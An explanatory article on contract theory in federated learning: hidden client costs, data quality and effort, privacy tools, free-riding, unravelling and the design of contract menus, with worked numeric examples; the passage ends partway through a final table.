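# Hidden costs, data quality and effort in federated learning: how a server can contract with clients it cannot observe

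## What the server sees and what only the clients know

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients. A central server coordinates the training, and the clients keep their data and send back only changes to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for mobile phones, whose messages and photos are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to upload. Google has since used it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri, and other groups have trained models on the records of several hospitals or the transactions of several banks, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

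Federated learning protects clients' data by keeping it from the server, so the server cannot inspect the data used for training. It also does not know what taking part costs each client, and it cannot watch the clients train. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal sets terms for an agent who knows or does something the principal cannot observe. Here the server is the principal and the client is the agent. A contract can only depend on things the server can observe, so the possible terms depend on what the server and client exchange in each round of training.

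### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, is federated averaging. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model parameters, w. Client k holds n_k examples. It splits them into small batches and, after each batch, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. It goes through its data E times and returns the resulting parameters, w_k. The server then forms the next model as a weighted average:

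w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where n is the total number of examples across the clients in the average. A client with 600 examples therefore counts ten times as much as a client with 60.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how federated learning runs on Android phones. A phone contacts the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server sees the connection, and a check called remote attestation gives it some assurance that the device and the app are genuine. The server usually invites 30% more phones than it needs, because 6% to 10% drop out and others are too slow.

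The server cannot see the training. With 600 examples, batches of ten and five passes, an honest client takes 300 steps, while a client that stops after one pass takes 60. Both return a list of numbers of the same length. Google's phones also send back logs of how long training ran, how much memory it used and which errors occurred. In one population, 75% of sessions ended in a successful upload, 22% finished too late for the server to accept the result, and 2% broke off early. These logs help find faults, but the client's own software writes them, so they are not independent evidence of the work done.

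| Step | What the server observes | What clients report | What the server never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model goes out | Which clients connect, and when | That they are ready to train | What joining costs them |
| Clients train | How long the reply takes | Running time, memory use, errors | The examples, the accuracy of the labels, the passes actually run |
| Updates come back | Each update, unless a privacy tool hides it | The number of examples | Whether the update came from honest work on real data |
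| The server averages | The new model, and its score on a validation set if the server has one | Nothing further | What each client's data could have added under full effort |

### The sample count is the client's own word

McMahan and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't show how the server gets the weight n_k, because the client returns only its parameters. In the production version that Bonawitz and colleagues print, the client sends the weight itself. It computes a number n (which in their code counts batches), multiplies its parameter change by n, and returns both the weighted change and n. The server then divides the sum of the weighted changes by the sum of the weights, so both the numerator and the denominator come from the clients.

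A client can shift the average update by overstating how many examples it has. Suppose ten clients with 100 examples each train a model with one parameter. Training raises the parameter by 1 at nine clients and lowers it by 1 at the tenth, so the average change is +0.8 if every client reports its true count. If the tenth client reports 300 examples and scales its change to match, its weight rises from 10% to 25% and the average falls to (900 − 300) / 1,200 = +0.5.

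Many contract designs nevertheless assume the server can observe the count. Ding, Fang and Huang, in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, offer clients a reward for training on a stated number of examples. A footnote explains that the server can know this number because it is the aggregation weight. That is true only if clients report the weight honestly, and a reward per example gives them a reason to overstate it. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, treat data size as unknown to the server. Their contract pays for processor speed instead, and the server withholds payment from clients that misbehave, which assumes it can detect misbehavior. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, explicitly classify data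 size as a "self-report based" measure of contribution.

In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 clients training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They gave the clients different mixes of classes and drew ten at random for each round. When one client claimed three times its true amount of data, accuracy fell by 2.58% under federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.79% under three related algorithms. Ten clients per round is closer to a group of hospitals than to a system of phones. In a round of 300 equal clients, the same lie would raise the liar's weight in the average from 0.33% to about 1%.

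A client may tell such a lie to pull the shared model towards its own needs, as well as for money. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) analyses a client that multiplies its reports by a constant greater than 1 while the other clients follow the protocol. The client can gain from this if it has enough untypical data.

How much this matters in practice depends on who controls the software. On an attested phone, the app computes the count, and the owner would have to tamper with the app to change it. A hospital that runs its own training server can enter any number it likes unless there are further checks. Even on phones, attestation covers only the device, not the data. Bonawitz and colleagues mention that "content farms" could steer a model using genuine phones, but they don't address that threat.

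### How privacy tools widen the gap

So far the server could look at each update, but there are good reasons to prevent this. A keyboard model typically has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and that parameter changes only if the word occurs in the training text. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the words the user has recently typed, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*.

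Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number; one adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second share the number 30, the first and third 80, and the second and third 45. The first client sends 5 + 30 + 80, which wraps to 15. The second sends 7 − 30 + 45 = 22, and the third sends 9 − 80 − 45, which wraps to 84. Each number alone looks random, but 15 + 22 + 84 wraps to 21, the true sum. The full protocol adds further secrets so that the server can still recover the sum when clients drop out. *DisAgg* (2026) aims to do this more efficiently while still revealing only the total to the server.

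This is a serious loss for someone designing a contract. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the weighted changes and the sum of the counts, so the protocol can hide each client's example count as well as its update. A server that wants to pay per example then has to collect the counts another way, and it has no individual updates to check them against.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, describe a "fundamental tension" between secure aggregation and judging contributions. The server holds the models from before and after the round. A natural way to value a client is to measure how much worse the new model would be without its update, but only that client can subtract its own update, so it would have to score itself while standing to gain from a high score.

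Differential privacy, another way to hide information, is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would look almost the same whether or not any one client's data went into it. Systems achieve it by adding random noise, and the effect on what the server sees depends on who adds that noise. In the central form, the server adds it after aggregation, so the noise does not stop the server from reading individual updates. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google trained more than thirty Gboard language models this way. In the local form, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything. If the true value is around 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a single update is nearly unreadable, but the noise in the average over 10,000 clients has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The server can therefore still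 train a model while learning almost nothing about what each client contributed.

The distributed form lies between these two. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) has each client add a little noise to its update, then combines the updates through secure aggregation so that the server sees only a noisy sum. The noise on a single update is usually too weak to protect it alone, so most of the protection comes from the aggregation.

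In Google's newest system, described in a 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted examples once and no longer train the model themselves. Training runs inside trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator and proves to outsiders which program it is running. This removes the problem of clients putting too little effort into training. The operator still cannot read the examples, so their quality remains as hidden as before.

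### Unusual data and poor data can look alike

A server that receives every update in full may still misjudge the quality of a client's data. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) points out that a server which receives parameters cannot check the data for errors. It has to infer quality from the size or direction of an update, or from the model's error on the client's examples. Bad data can affect these measures, but so can data that are merely different from other clients' data.

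Two hospitals may both send updates that point away from the average, one because it treats many patients with a rare disease and labels their scans correctly, the other because it labels ordinary patients' scans carelessly. The shared model makes large errors on the scans of both. *FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained mostly on common classes does badly on rare ones whether or not the labels are right, so high error can mean wrong labels, rare but correct examples, or data from a different setting. When clients' data differed strongly, methods that relied on error alone threw out many correct labels as noise.

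Research on defending against hostile clients faces the same difficulty. *ProDiGy* (2025) observes that strong differences among honest clients can resemble an attack. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on clients with poor connections, avoids having to distinguish the two by assuming that all participants are honest.

A server that pays clients for closeness to the average will underpay a hospital that treats a rare disease, even though it may need that hospital's data most. For a contract, data quality means how much a client's data help with the server's task, so the same records can be valuable for one task and worthless for another.

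### What taking part costs a client

The other half of the hidden information is cost. Kang and colleagues give the usual formulas for the time and energy that computation takes. If one example needs c processor cycles, a pass over s examples at processor speed f takes c·s/f seconds and uses ζ·c·s·f² units of energy, where ζ is a constant of the chip. Running twice as fast halves the time and quadruples the energy. The server doesn't know which chip the client has or what else the client could be doing with it.

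Communication is often a greater burden on a phone than computation. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less. An early Gboard model had about 1.4 million parameters, or 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each, so an uncompressed update would take about six seconds to send at 1 megabyte per second. Users on metered plans would pay for that data. Privacy tools add more traffic. The 2016 secure aggregation protocol multiplied it by 1.73 for about a thousand users and a million parameters.

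Data collection costs almost nothing on a keyboard, because the next word the user types is the label, but in a hospital a specialist may have to label each scan. The last cost is the loss of privacy, which is hard to value even for the client. An update might reveal information about patients or customers, and a firm's update might also reveal information to competitors. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, argue that hospitals with excellent data may hold back because they would bear these costs largely for the benefit of participants with worse data.

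Contract models reduce most of this to a single number. In Ding and colleagues' version, training costs a client θ per example. If the client trains on s examples and replies in time, it receives a reward r, so its payoff is r − θs. Only the client knows θ.

### Phones are enrolled, organisations bargain

These costs are handled very differently in the two main settings. Phone systems usually enrol devices without payment and try to keep the owner's cost close to zero by training only while the phone is charging and idle. Google lets owners opt out, while Apple's system, described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), admits only owners who have opted in, but owners don't negotiate terms with either company.

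Phones often fail to contribute for logistical reasons. In one 38-day training run under Google's older system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. Paying the owners would have done little to get most of these devices to contribute. The count covers only available devices, so it doesn't measure how many owners would join or leave for money.

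Hospitals, banks and other firms are few, and each knows roughly what its data are worth. They have lawyers, labelling budgets and competitors, and if one refuses to take part, the server can lose much of the training data. They can bargain over money, access to the finished model, and who sees their updates. Ding and colleagues use Gboard as their running example, but the client they describe weighs each offer against a private cost, and so behaves more like a hospital than a phone owner.

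### Types, effort and the terms of contract theory

Contract theory divides what the server cannot see into what exists before the contract and what the client chooses after accepting it. The first is the client's *type*, which includes its cost per example and the quality of the records it already holds. The second is its *effort*, such as how many passes it runs or how carefully it labels new data. The client already knows its type when the server makes an offer. If the client accepts, it chooses its effort, and the server then pays based on whatever it can observe. The same quantity can belong to either category. For example, a thousand records are part of a hospital's type if it already holds them, but count as effort if it gathers them because the contract rewards them.

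*Adverse selection* is harm that arises because clients know their types and the server does not. If the server offers every hospital 2 cents per record, a hospital that spends 3 cents per record on careful labelling refuses, while one that spends 1 cent on careless labelling accepts.

*Moral hazard* is harm that arises because the server cannot observe clients' effort. For example, a client might accept payment for five passes over its data but run only one to save electricity. In the extreme case, called free-riding, the client does no training.

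A workable contract must meet two conditions. The *participation constraint*, or individual rationality, requires that a client do at least as well by joining as by staying out. A hospital with a cost of 3 cents per record will not supply 100 records for less than 300 cents. Kang and colleagues set the value of staying out at zero, which is too low if outsiders receive the finished model anyway. The *incentive constraint*, or incentive compatibility, requires that a client do best by choosing the offer or taking the action intended for it. A low-cost hospital must not gain by picking the offer meant for a high-cost one, and a client paid for five training passes must not gain by running only one.

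The remaining terms describe what hidden information costs the server. Suppose each record costs half the hospitals 1 cent and the other half 3 cents, and the server wants 100 records from each hospital. The *first-best* is the best outcome when the server knows everything. In this example, it pays each low-cost hospital 100 cents and each high-cost hospital 300, and none of them makes a profit. Ding and colleagues also find that every client's payoff is zero in their full-information benchmark.

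If the server cannot tell the hospitals apart, the cheap one can take the 300-cent offer and keep 200 cents above its cost. This surplus, which a client keeps because the server does not know its type, is called its *information rent*. The server can reduce the rent by making the expensive hospital's offer smaller, for instance 40 records for 120 cents. A cheap hospital would gain only 80 cents from that offer, so 180 cents is enough to keep it on the 100-record offer. For one hospital of each kind, the server then pays 300 cents for 140 records instead of 600 cents for 200, and it comes out ahead if the 60 lost records are worth less than 300 cents to it. The *second-best* is the best outcome the server can reach given what it cannot observe. Here it is the menu of offers that best balances records lost against rent saved.

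## What hidden types and hidden effort do to training

In the hospital example, every record was equally useful and only the costs differed. Hidden types do more damage when the clients with the highest costs also hold the best data, because a flat payment then drives away the clients whose data is most useful. With hidden effort, the clients stay but stop putting in effort. The server gets a disappointing model in both cases, but each problem requires a different change to the contract.

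### A flat price drives out the best data

Suppose five clients hold data worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to the server. Taking part costs each client 70% of its data's value, perhaps because careful labelling is expensive, so the costs are 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70. All five trades are worth making, and together they produce a surplus of 90, since the data are worth 300 and cost 210.

The server knows the range of data values but not which client holds which data. It offers every client the same price, equal to the average value of the participating clients' data, and lowers the price as that average falls.

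| Data values of those taking part | Price | Who leaves | Total surplus if all of them trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The client worth 100, whose cost is 70 | 90 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | The client worth 80, whose cost is 56 | 60 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The client worth 60, whose cost is 42 | 36 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | Nobody | 18 |

The server would have paid the best client 80 for data worth 100, and the client would have accepted. The deal fails because the client cannot prove how good its data is, and any other client could claim to have data just as good.

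The server loses money if it pays enough to keep all five clients, because at a price of 70 each it pays 350 for data worth 300. Its most profitable single price is 14, which attracts only the worst client and earns a profit of 6. A price of 28 would attract two clients but earn only 4. How many clients leave depends on their costs relative to the value of their data. None would leave if costs were 60% of value or less, and only the worst client would remain if costs were above 75%.

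*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes this argument about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price and the owners of good cars keep them. Economists call the chain of departures unravelling. Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) noted in its explanation of the award that researchers had used the laureates' methods to explain many institutions, especially types of contract.

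### When the reward is the model itself

Many federated clients are rewarded with the shared model instead of money, and that model's quality depends on everyone's data. A client with excellent data therefore compares the shared model with the one it could train alone. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) ask whether this comparison can start Akerlof's chain of departures.

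In this setting, all clients want a model for the same target task, but each draws its examples from a source that differs somewhat from the target. A client's θ measures this difference as the largest gap, over all the models the clients might train, between a model's error on the client's data and its error on the target. A θ of zero is ideal. Faulty sensors, careless labels or an unusual population raise it.

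A client that trains on n examples can count on an error no further above the best achievable than

2 · [α / (1 + n)^γ + β + θ]

where α, β and γ are constants that depend on the kind of model. More examples shrink the first term, but no number of examples shrinks θ. When clients pool their data, n becomes the total, and θ becomes the average over clients, weighted by how many examples each supplies. Each client multiplies this bound by a, the value it places on accuracy, and adds a cost of c per example it collects.

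Some convenient constants show what is at stake. Let a client's total burden, counted in examples, be

10,000 · [1 / (1 + n) + θ] + n

A client alone does best with 99 examples, whatever its θ, because θ doesn't change how much one more example helps. Client A has a θ of 0.01, so its burden alone is 100 + 100 + 99 = 299. Client B has a θ of 0.02, so its burden alone is 399. If they pool 70 examples each, the first term falls to 71 and the average θ is 0.015, so each bears 71 + 150 + 70 = 291, which is less than either would bear alone. But if B's θ is 0.03, each bears 341 when they pool. A then does better alone and leaves, even though B would be much better off if A stayed, since B's burden alone is 499.

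A server that knew every client's θ could avoid this. Capitaine and colleagues show that the arrangement with the highest total welfare includes every client, but only those with the best data contribute, and the rest just receive the model. Among the contributors, the server has to require less from those with better data, because they gain less from joining.

### Why asking about quality makes it worse

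If the server doesn't know θ, it might ask each client to declare it and then apply the same arrangement. A client that claims better data gets a lighter workload. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every pure Nash equilibrium of this scheme, the coalition is either empty or contains only the client with the worst data. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no client can gain by changing only its own choice, and it is pure if no client picks its action at random.

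The proof turns on one formula. The server asks each contributor for so many examples that, if all declarations were true, the contributor would be exactly as well off as it is alone. Call a client's exaggeration its true θ minus its declared θ. When clients exaggerate, a contributor's payoff becomes

payoff alone + 2a · (own exaggeration − average exaggeration)

where the average weights contributors by the examples they supply. A client's own exaggeration lightens its workload, while everyone's exaggeration makes the model worse than the server expected.

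A contributor who exaggerates less than average is better off alone, so it leaves. Since the contributors cannot all exaggerate more than average, those who remain must all exaggerate by the same amount. Each could still gain by exaggerating a little more, until all of them declare the best value the server allows. Because their declarations and exaggerations are then the same, their true θ must be the same too. Capitaine and colleagues assume that no two clients have the same true θ, so at most one contributor is left.

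That contributor is also the only member, because with two or more members the server would ask for more data than one of them would supply. It must be the worst client, because if a better client were the only member, the worst could join, make the same claim and gain from the better client's data.

In the example, suppose A and B, whose true values are 0.01 and 0.02, both declare 0.01. A hasn't exaggerated and B has exaggerated by 0.01, so the average exaggeration is 0.005. Each client's burden is now 349, which is 50 more than the 299 A would bear training alone and 50 less than the 399 B would. A therefore leaves, and B remains in a coalition of one, which is the same as training alone. So nobody gains from federated learning, whether the coalition is empty or holds only the worst client.

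### What the collapse depends on

This result is proved but not tested in experiments, and it depends on several assumptions. One is that all clients make the same trade-off between accuracy and cost, which lets the server work out from a declared θ how well a client would do alone. Capitaine and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption as a next step. If clients' trade-offs differed, a hospital with excellent data but very high collection costs might gain enough from other clients' examples to stay.

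The theorem also assumes that there are no payments. If payments were allowed, the server could use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges or pays each client according to its effect on everyone else's welfare, so that each client does best by reporting honestly. That mechanism would have to pay some clients, so a server that can only hand out models cannot use it.

The collapse is total partly because the server leaves contributors none of the gain from pooling. In the example, a plain request for 70 examples each keeps both clients, since A bears 291 instead of 299. A server that leaves contributors some of that gain can tolerate moderate differences in quality, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The clients also judge the shared model by a worst-case bound, in which data unlike the target always do harm. A client that could test the shared model might find it better than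 the bound suggests.

The server acts on clients' declarations without checking them. Capitaine and colleagues show that if the server can estimate each client's θ from a small sample of that client's data, full membership becomes an equilibrium with high probability.

### Everyone joins and one client works

Free-riding is different because every client can stay in the federation even if they all stop doing the work. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies clients that decide how much data to collect after they learn the terms. Under the standard terms, every client receives the model trained on all the data, no matter how much it contributed.

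Each client's payoff is the accuracy of its model minus c for every example it collects. As a running example, they use the accuracy curve

accuracy = a_max − 2 · √(k / m)

where m is the number of examples and k the difficulty of the task. Each further example helps less than the one before. A client alone stops when one more example adds only as much accuracy as it costs, which happens at m = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3).

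Take a_max = 95% and k = 1, and measure costs in percentage points of accuracy. Each training example costs client A 0.0001 points, client B eight times as much and client C 27 times as much.

| Client | Examples alone | Accuracy minus cost, alone | Examples when all get the full model | Accuracy minus cost, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 93 − 1 = 92 | 10,000 | 93 − 1 = 92 |
| B | 2,500 | 91 − 2 = 89 | 0 | 93 − 0 = 93 |
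| C | 1,111 | 89 − 3 = 86 | 0 | 93 − 0 = 93 |

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this outcome is general: only the client with the lowest cost per example collects data, and it collects no more than it would alone. Once A has supplied 10,000 examples, another one would raise accuracy by 0.0001 points. That gain equals A's cost of collecting it but is only an eighth of B's, so B collects nothing. If B contributed 1,000 examples anyway, A would collect 1,000 fewer and the model would be no better.

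Federated learning has therefore reduced the total from 13,611 examples to 10,000. Yet no client has a reason to leave, because B and C are better off and A is no worse off. The loss is the data that nobody collects, since A would collect about 20,800 examples if it took account of the benefit to all three clients.

The outcome is worse for hard tasks. A self-driving car company gets no value from a model that fails the safety regulator's test, and may find it too expensive to collect enough data alone. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if this is true even for the company with the lowest costs, no company collects any data, although together they could afford the task. Both results require one client to have lower costs than all the others; if clients tie for the lowest cost, they may split the work.

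The server in this theorem can see how much each client contributes, but clients free-ride because the reward ignores that information. When effort is hidden, the server must offer the same flat terms. If it can observe contributions, it can give larger contributors a more accurate model, which Karimireddy and colleagues call accuracy shaping. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) also traces free-riding to rewards based directly on the shared model's accuracy, and replaces them with individual scores. It treats the equilibrium in which every client's best effort level is zero as a separate problem.

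### When clients need different data

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that data are exchangeable, meaning that an example helps every client equally, no matter who collected it. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this on images of handwritten characters from two writers. For each training set size, they varied the share of images that came from the first writer and repeated the training 100 times. At every size, the model's loss on the first writer's characters fell as that share rose. The test was small, with only two writers, but the pattern fits what other researchers have found about personalised models.

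If other clients' data are a poor substitute for its own, a client has a reason to collect some itself. Suppose that in the case above, another client's example is worth a tenth as much to a client as one of its own. A then collects about 9,850 examples and B about 1,500. C still collects nothing, because a tenth of the others' data exceeds the 1,111 examples it would want alone. If clients' data were worth nothing to each other, each client would collect as much as it does alone.

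Differences in how much accuracy clients need have a similar effect. A client that values accuracy very highly behaves like one with low costs. For example, a hospital whose regulator requires 94% accuracy will keep collecting data when the shared model stops at 93%.

These differences change which clients work, but they don't remove the underlying problem. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) gives every client its own benefit function, which can depend on who supplied each example. Without payments, a client in that model still weighs its cost only against its own benefit, however much its data would help others.

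When clients have different data, there can also be several equilibria that require very different numbers of examples. Procaccia and colleagues describe two clients, Alice and Bob, who each need a model that handles two kinds of example. Suppose 98% of Alice's examples are of the first kind and 2% of the second, while Bob's proportions are the reverse. Each client requires at least a 95% chance that the combined data cover both kinds. If each contributes one example, that chance is 96%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 examples to be 95% sure of seeing the second kind. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, Bob already has what he needs, and Alice cannot contribute less without missing her target.

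Alice and Bob could solve their problem by agreeing to collect one example each, but in other cases even the best equilibrium is wasteful. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case in which Bob's data occasionally contain an example that would save Alice a lot of work. Bob never collects any data, because any model is already accurate enough for him. The ratio between the cost of the best equilibrium and the lowest possible cost has no upper limit, though it grows slowly. With a 5% chance of failure, the formula in their proof gives a ratio of about 2.5 when the tolerated error is 1%, and 3.3 when it is 0.1%.

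There may also be no stable division of work. In another of their examples, three clients each hold data that one of the others needs. When one client contributes, a second is still short of data and starts contributing too. The first can then rely on the second and stops, which leaves the third short. An equilibrium exists only if clients choose their contributions at random. A server would see work pass from client to client even though their data and costs had not changed.

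### Telling the causes apart

Membership is the easiest sign of which problem the server faces, since it knows who connects even when secure aggregation hides their updates. When data quality is hidden, the clients that could train a better model alone leave, and those that stay may work as hard as before. When effort is hidden, clients have a strong incentive to stay and collect the model. It therefore suggests free-riding if all the clients stay but the model stops improving, and adverse selection if several respected hospitals leave.

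These clues are not conclusive. A hospital may leave because its costs are high, even if its data are ordinary, and a weak update may come from poor data or from skipped training. Changing the terms is a better test. In the five-client example, raising the flat price from 30 to 70 brings back the three best clients. In the free-riding example, paying every member the same bonus changes nothing, because one more example still costs B eight times what B gains from it. A reward for each additional example would change B's decision if the server can check those examples.

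Compulsory membership also separates the causes, because it prevents departures without giving anyone a reason to work. Karimireddy and colleagues predict that a law requiring car companies to share their driving data would lead most of them to stop collecting any. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, reach a similar conclusion for banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. All the banks benefit from detection, but a bank that flags a customer bears the compliance cost itself and may lose business to competitors, so it gains by under-reporting risk. In their simulations, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of first-best welfare, barely more than the 54% the banks achieved alone. Rewarding reports that later proved accurate raised the figure to 87%. Ni and colleagues use these numbers, which come from a calibrated model, to illustrate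 the theory.

The table shows the expected effects of each cause acting alone. Several causes can be present at once in real systems, so the most informative test is to change one term at a time and score the model on the same validation set before and after each change.

| Cause | Who leaves | What degrades | Change in terms that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data quality | Clients that could train a better model alone | The average quality of the data, while the remaining clients keep working | Base the terms on tested quality: the best clients return, and the model improves by more than the extra volume explains |
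| Hidden costs | Clients with high costs, whatever their data are worth | The amount and variety of data, and the quality too if careful work costs more | Raise the flat payment: clients return, but the model improves only as much as extra data of the same kind would allow |
| Hidden effort | Nobody, as long as free-riders still receive the model | New data and training per client, while membership holds steady | Raise the flat payment: nothing changes. Reward checked work: contributions rise |
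| Poor coordination among clients with different data | Often nobody, though work may shift from client to client | Some clients do far more work than the group needs | Propose a division of work and leave the rewards alone: clients keep to it if none can gain by deviating |

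## Designing a contract menu when costs are private

Raising a flat payment brings back clients with high costs, but the server also pays more to every client who would have joined for less. A contract menu avoids some of this extra expense. The server posts several offers, each with a payment for a set number of training examples, or samples. It designs the offers so that clients with different costs choose different ones. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe contract theory as the most common approach to incentives in federated learning with a central server.

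The server needs a menu only if it cannot find out the clients' costs directly. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that it sometimes can, since anyone can estimate what it costs to drive a car for one more data point or to have a crowd worker label one. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where it cannot. Investment firms that pool their data pay analysts different wages, and firms that pool processors face different prices and maintenance bills. The server would need an expensive audit to check any costs these firms reported.

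### From many constraints to a few

Suppose there are I types of client, numbered from lowest cost to highest, and a client of type i spends θ_i on each sample, so that θ_1 < θ_2 < … < θ_I. The server writes a menu with one offer for each type, which pays r_i for s_i samples. A longer menu or a round of questions beforehand would not help the server, because it can directly offer the outcome that each type would reach under a more elaborate procedure. Economists call this the revelation principle.

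The offers must meet two sets of constraints:

Participation: r_i − θ_i s_i ≥ 0, for every type i

Incentive: r_i − θ_i s_i ≥ r_j − θ_i s_j, for every pair of types i and j

With ten types, that makes 10 participation constraints and 90 incentive constraints, but nearly all of them follow from a few.

Only the participation constraint of the client type with the highest costs matters. Every other type could deliver the same samples at a lower cost, so if the highest-cost type breaks even on its offer, the others would profit from taking it. The incentive constraints guarantee that each of them earns at least as much from its own offer.

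The incentive constraints also fix the order of the quantities. Type 1 must prefer its own offer to type 2's, and the reverse:

r_1 − θ_1 s_1 ≥ r_2 − θ_1 s_2

r_2 − θ_2 s_2 ≥ r_1 − θ_2 s_1

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (θ_2 − θ_1)(s_1 − s_2) ≥ 0. Since θ_2 is the larger cost, s_1 must be at least as large as s_2. The same holds for any two types, so no menu lets the server buy more from a higher-cost client than from a lower-cost one.

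Because of this order, the server needs to compare only neighbouring types. Write U_i for type i's profit, r_i − θ_i s_i. If type 1 took type 2's offer, it would earn type 2's profit plus the cost it saves on each sample. Its own offer must therefore give it

U_1 ≥ U_2 + (θ_2 − θ_1) s_2

and in the same way U_2 ≥ U_3 + (θ_3 − θ_2) s_3. Combining the two gives

U_1 ≥ U_3 + (θ_3 − θ_2) s_3 + (θ_2 − θ_1) s_2

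Since s_2 is at least s_3, the right-hand side is at least U_3 + (θ_3 − θ_1) s_3, which is what type 1 would earn from type 3's offer. So a client who doesn't want the next smaller offer doesn't want any smaller one either.

The server now lowers the payments as far as it can. The costliest type makes zero profit, and every other type is indifferent between its own offer and the next smaller one, though an extra cent would make it prefer its own. Economists say that these constraints bind. Clients also have no reason to choose a larger offer, because the extra payment doesn't exceed what the extra samples would cost them.

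Ding and colleagues prove this reduction for federated clients who can meet the server's deadline. Wang and colleagues prove a version for clients who receive models instead of money. In that version, too, the client type with the highest cost gains nothing by joining.

### The payment rule

Working up from the costliest type gives the payment for every offer:

r_i = θ_i s_i + (θ_{i+1} − θ_i) s_{i+1} + … + (θ_I − θ_{I−1}) s_I

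The term θ_i s_i covers the client's own cost. The rest is the client's information rent, which depends on how much the server buys from higher-cost types, not on how much it buys from this type.

In an example with three types of client, the costs are 1, 2 and 3 cents per sample, and the server wants 30, 20 and 10 samples respectively. It pays the highest-cost type 30 cents, which just covers that type's cost. The middle type gets its cost of 40 cents plus a rent of 10, and the lowest-cost type gets its cost of 30 cents plus a rent of 20 + 10. The table shows what each type would earn from each offer, in cents.

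| Client's cost per sample | 30 samples for 60 | 20 samples for 50 | 10 samples for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −30 | −10 | 0 |

If the server bought only 5 samples from each client with the highest costs, it would save 15 cents on each of those clients and 5 cents on every other client.

### Two types, worked in full

The rule gives the payments for any quantities, but the server still has to choose the quantities. Suppose a sample costs half the clients 1 cent and the other half 2 cents. To the server, s samples from one client are worth 12√s cents, however many other clients take part. One more sample is worth about 6/√s cents, so each adds less than the one before.

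A server that knew each client's cost would buy samples until the next one was worth only what it cost. For a cheap client, 6/√s = 1 gives 36 samples, which are worth 72 cents and cost 36. For a costly client, 6/√s = 2 gives 9 samples, which are worth 36 cents and cost 18. The server would earn 36 cents from the cheap client and 18 from the costly one, or 27 per client on average.

If the server posts those two offers without knowing which clients are cheap, the cheap clients also take the smaller one. They earn 9 cents by supplying 9 samples for 18 cents, but would earn nothing by supplying 36 samples for 36 cents. The server then earns 18 cents per client. It could keep the efficient quantities by raising the payment for 36 samples by those 9 cents, to 45 cents, which would increase its earnings to 22.5 cents per client.

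It can do better by shrinking the small offer. Let that offer be s samples for 2s cents. A cheap client could make s cents on it, so the large offer has to pay 36 + s. The server's average earnings per client are then

½ (72 − 36 − s) + ½ (12√s − 2s) = 18 + 6√s − 1.5s

This is highest when 3/√s = 1.5, which gives s = 4. The best menu is therefore 36 samples for 40 cents or 4 samples for 8 cents, and the server earns 24 cents per client. It would earn 22.5 cents if s were 9, and 18 cents if s were 0 and it bought nothing from costly clients.

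| What the server does | Cheap client: samples, pay, profit | Costly client: samples, pay, profit | Server's earnings per client | Joint surplus per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every cost | 36, 36, 0 | 9, 18, 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Posts the same offers without knowing costs | 9, 18, 9 | 9, 18, 0 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Keeps efficient quantities and pays the rent | 36, 45, 9 | 9, 18, 0 | 22.5 | 27 |
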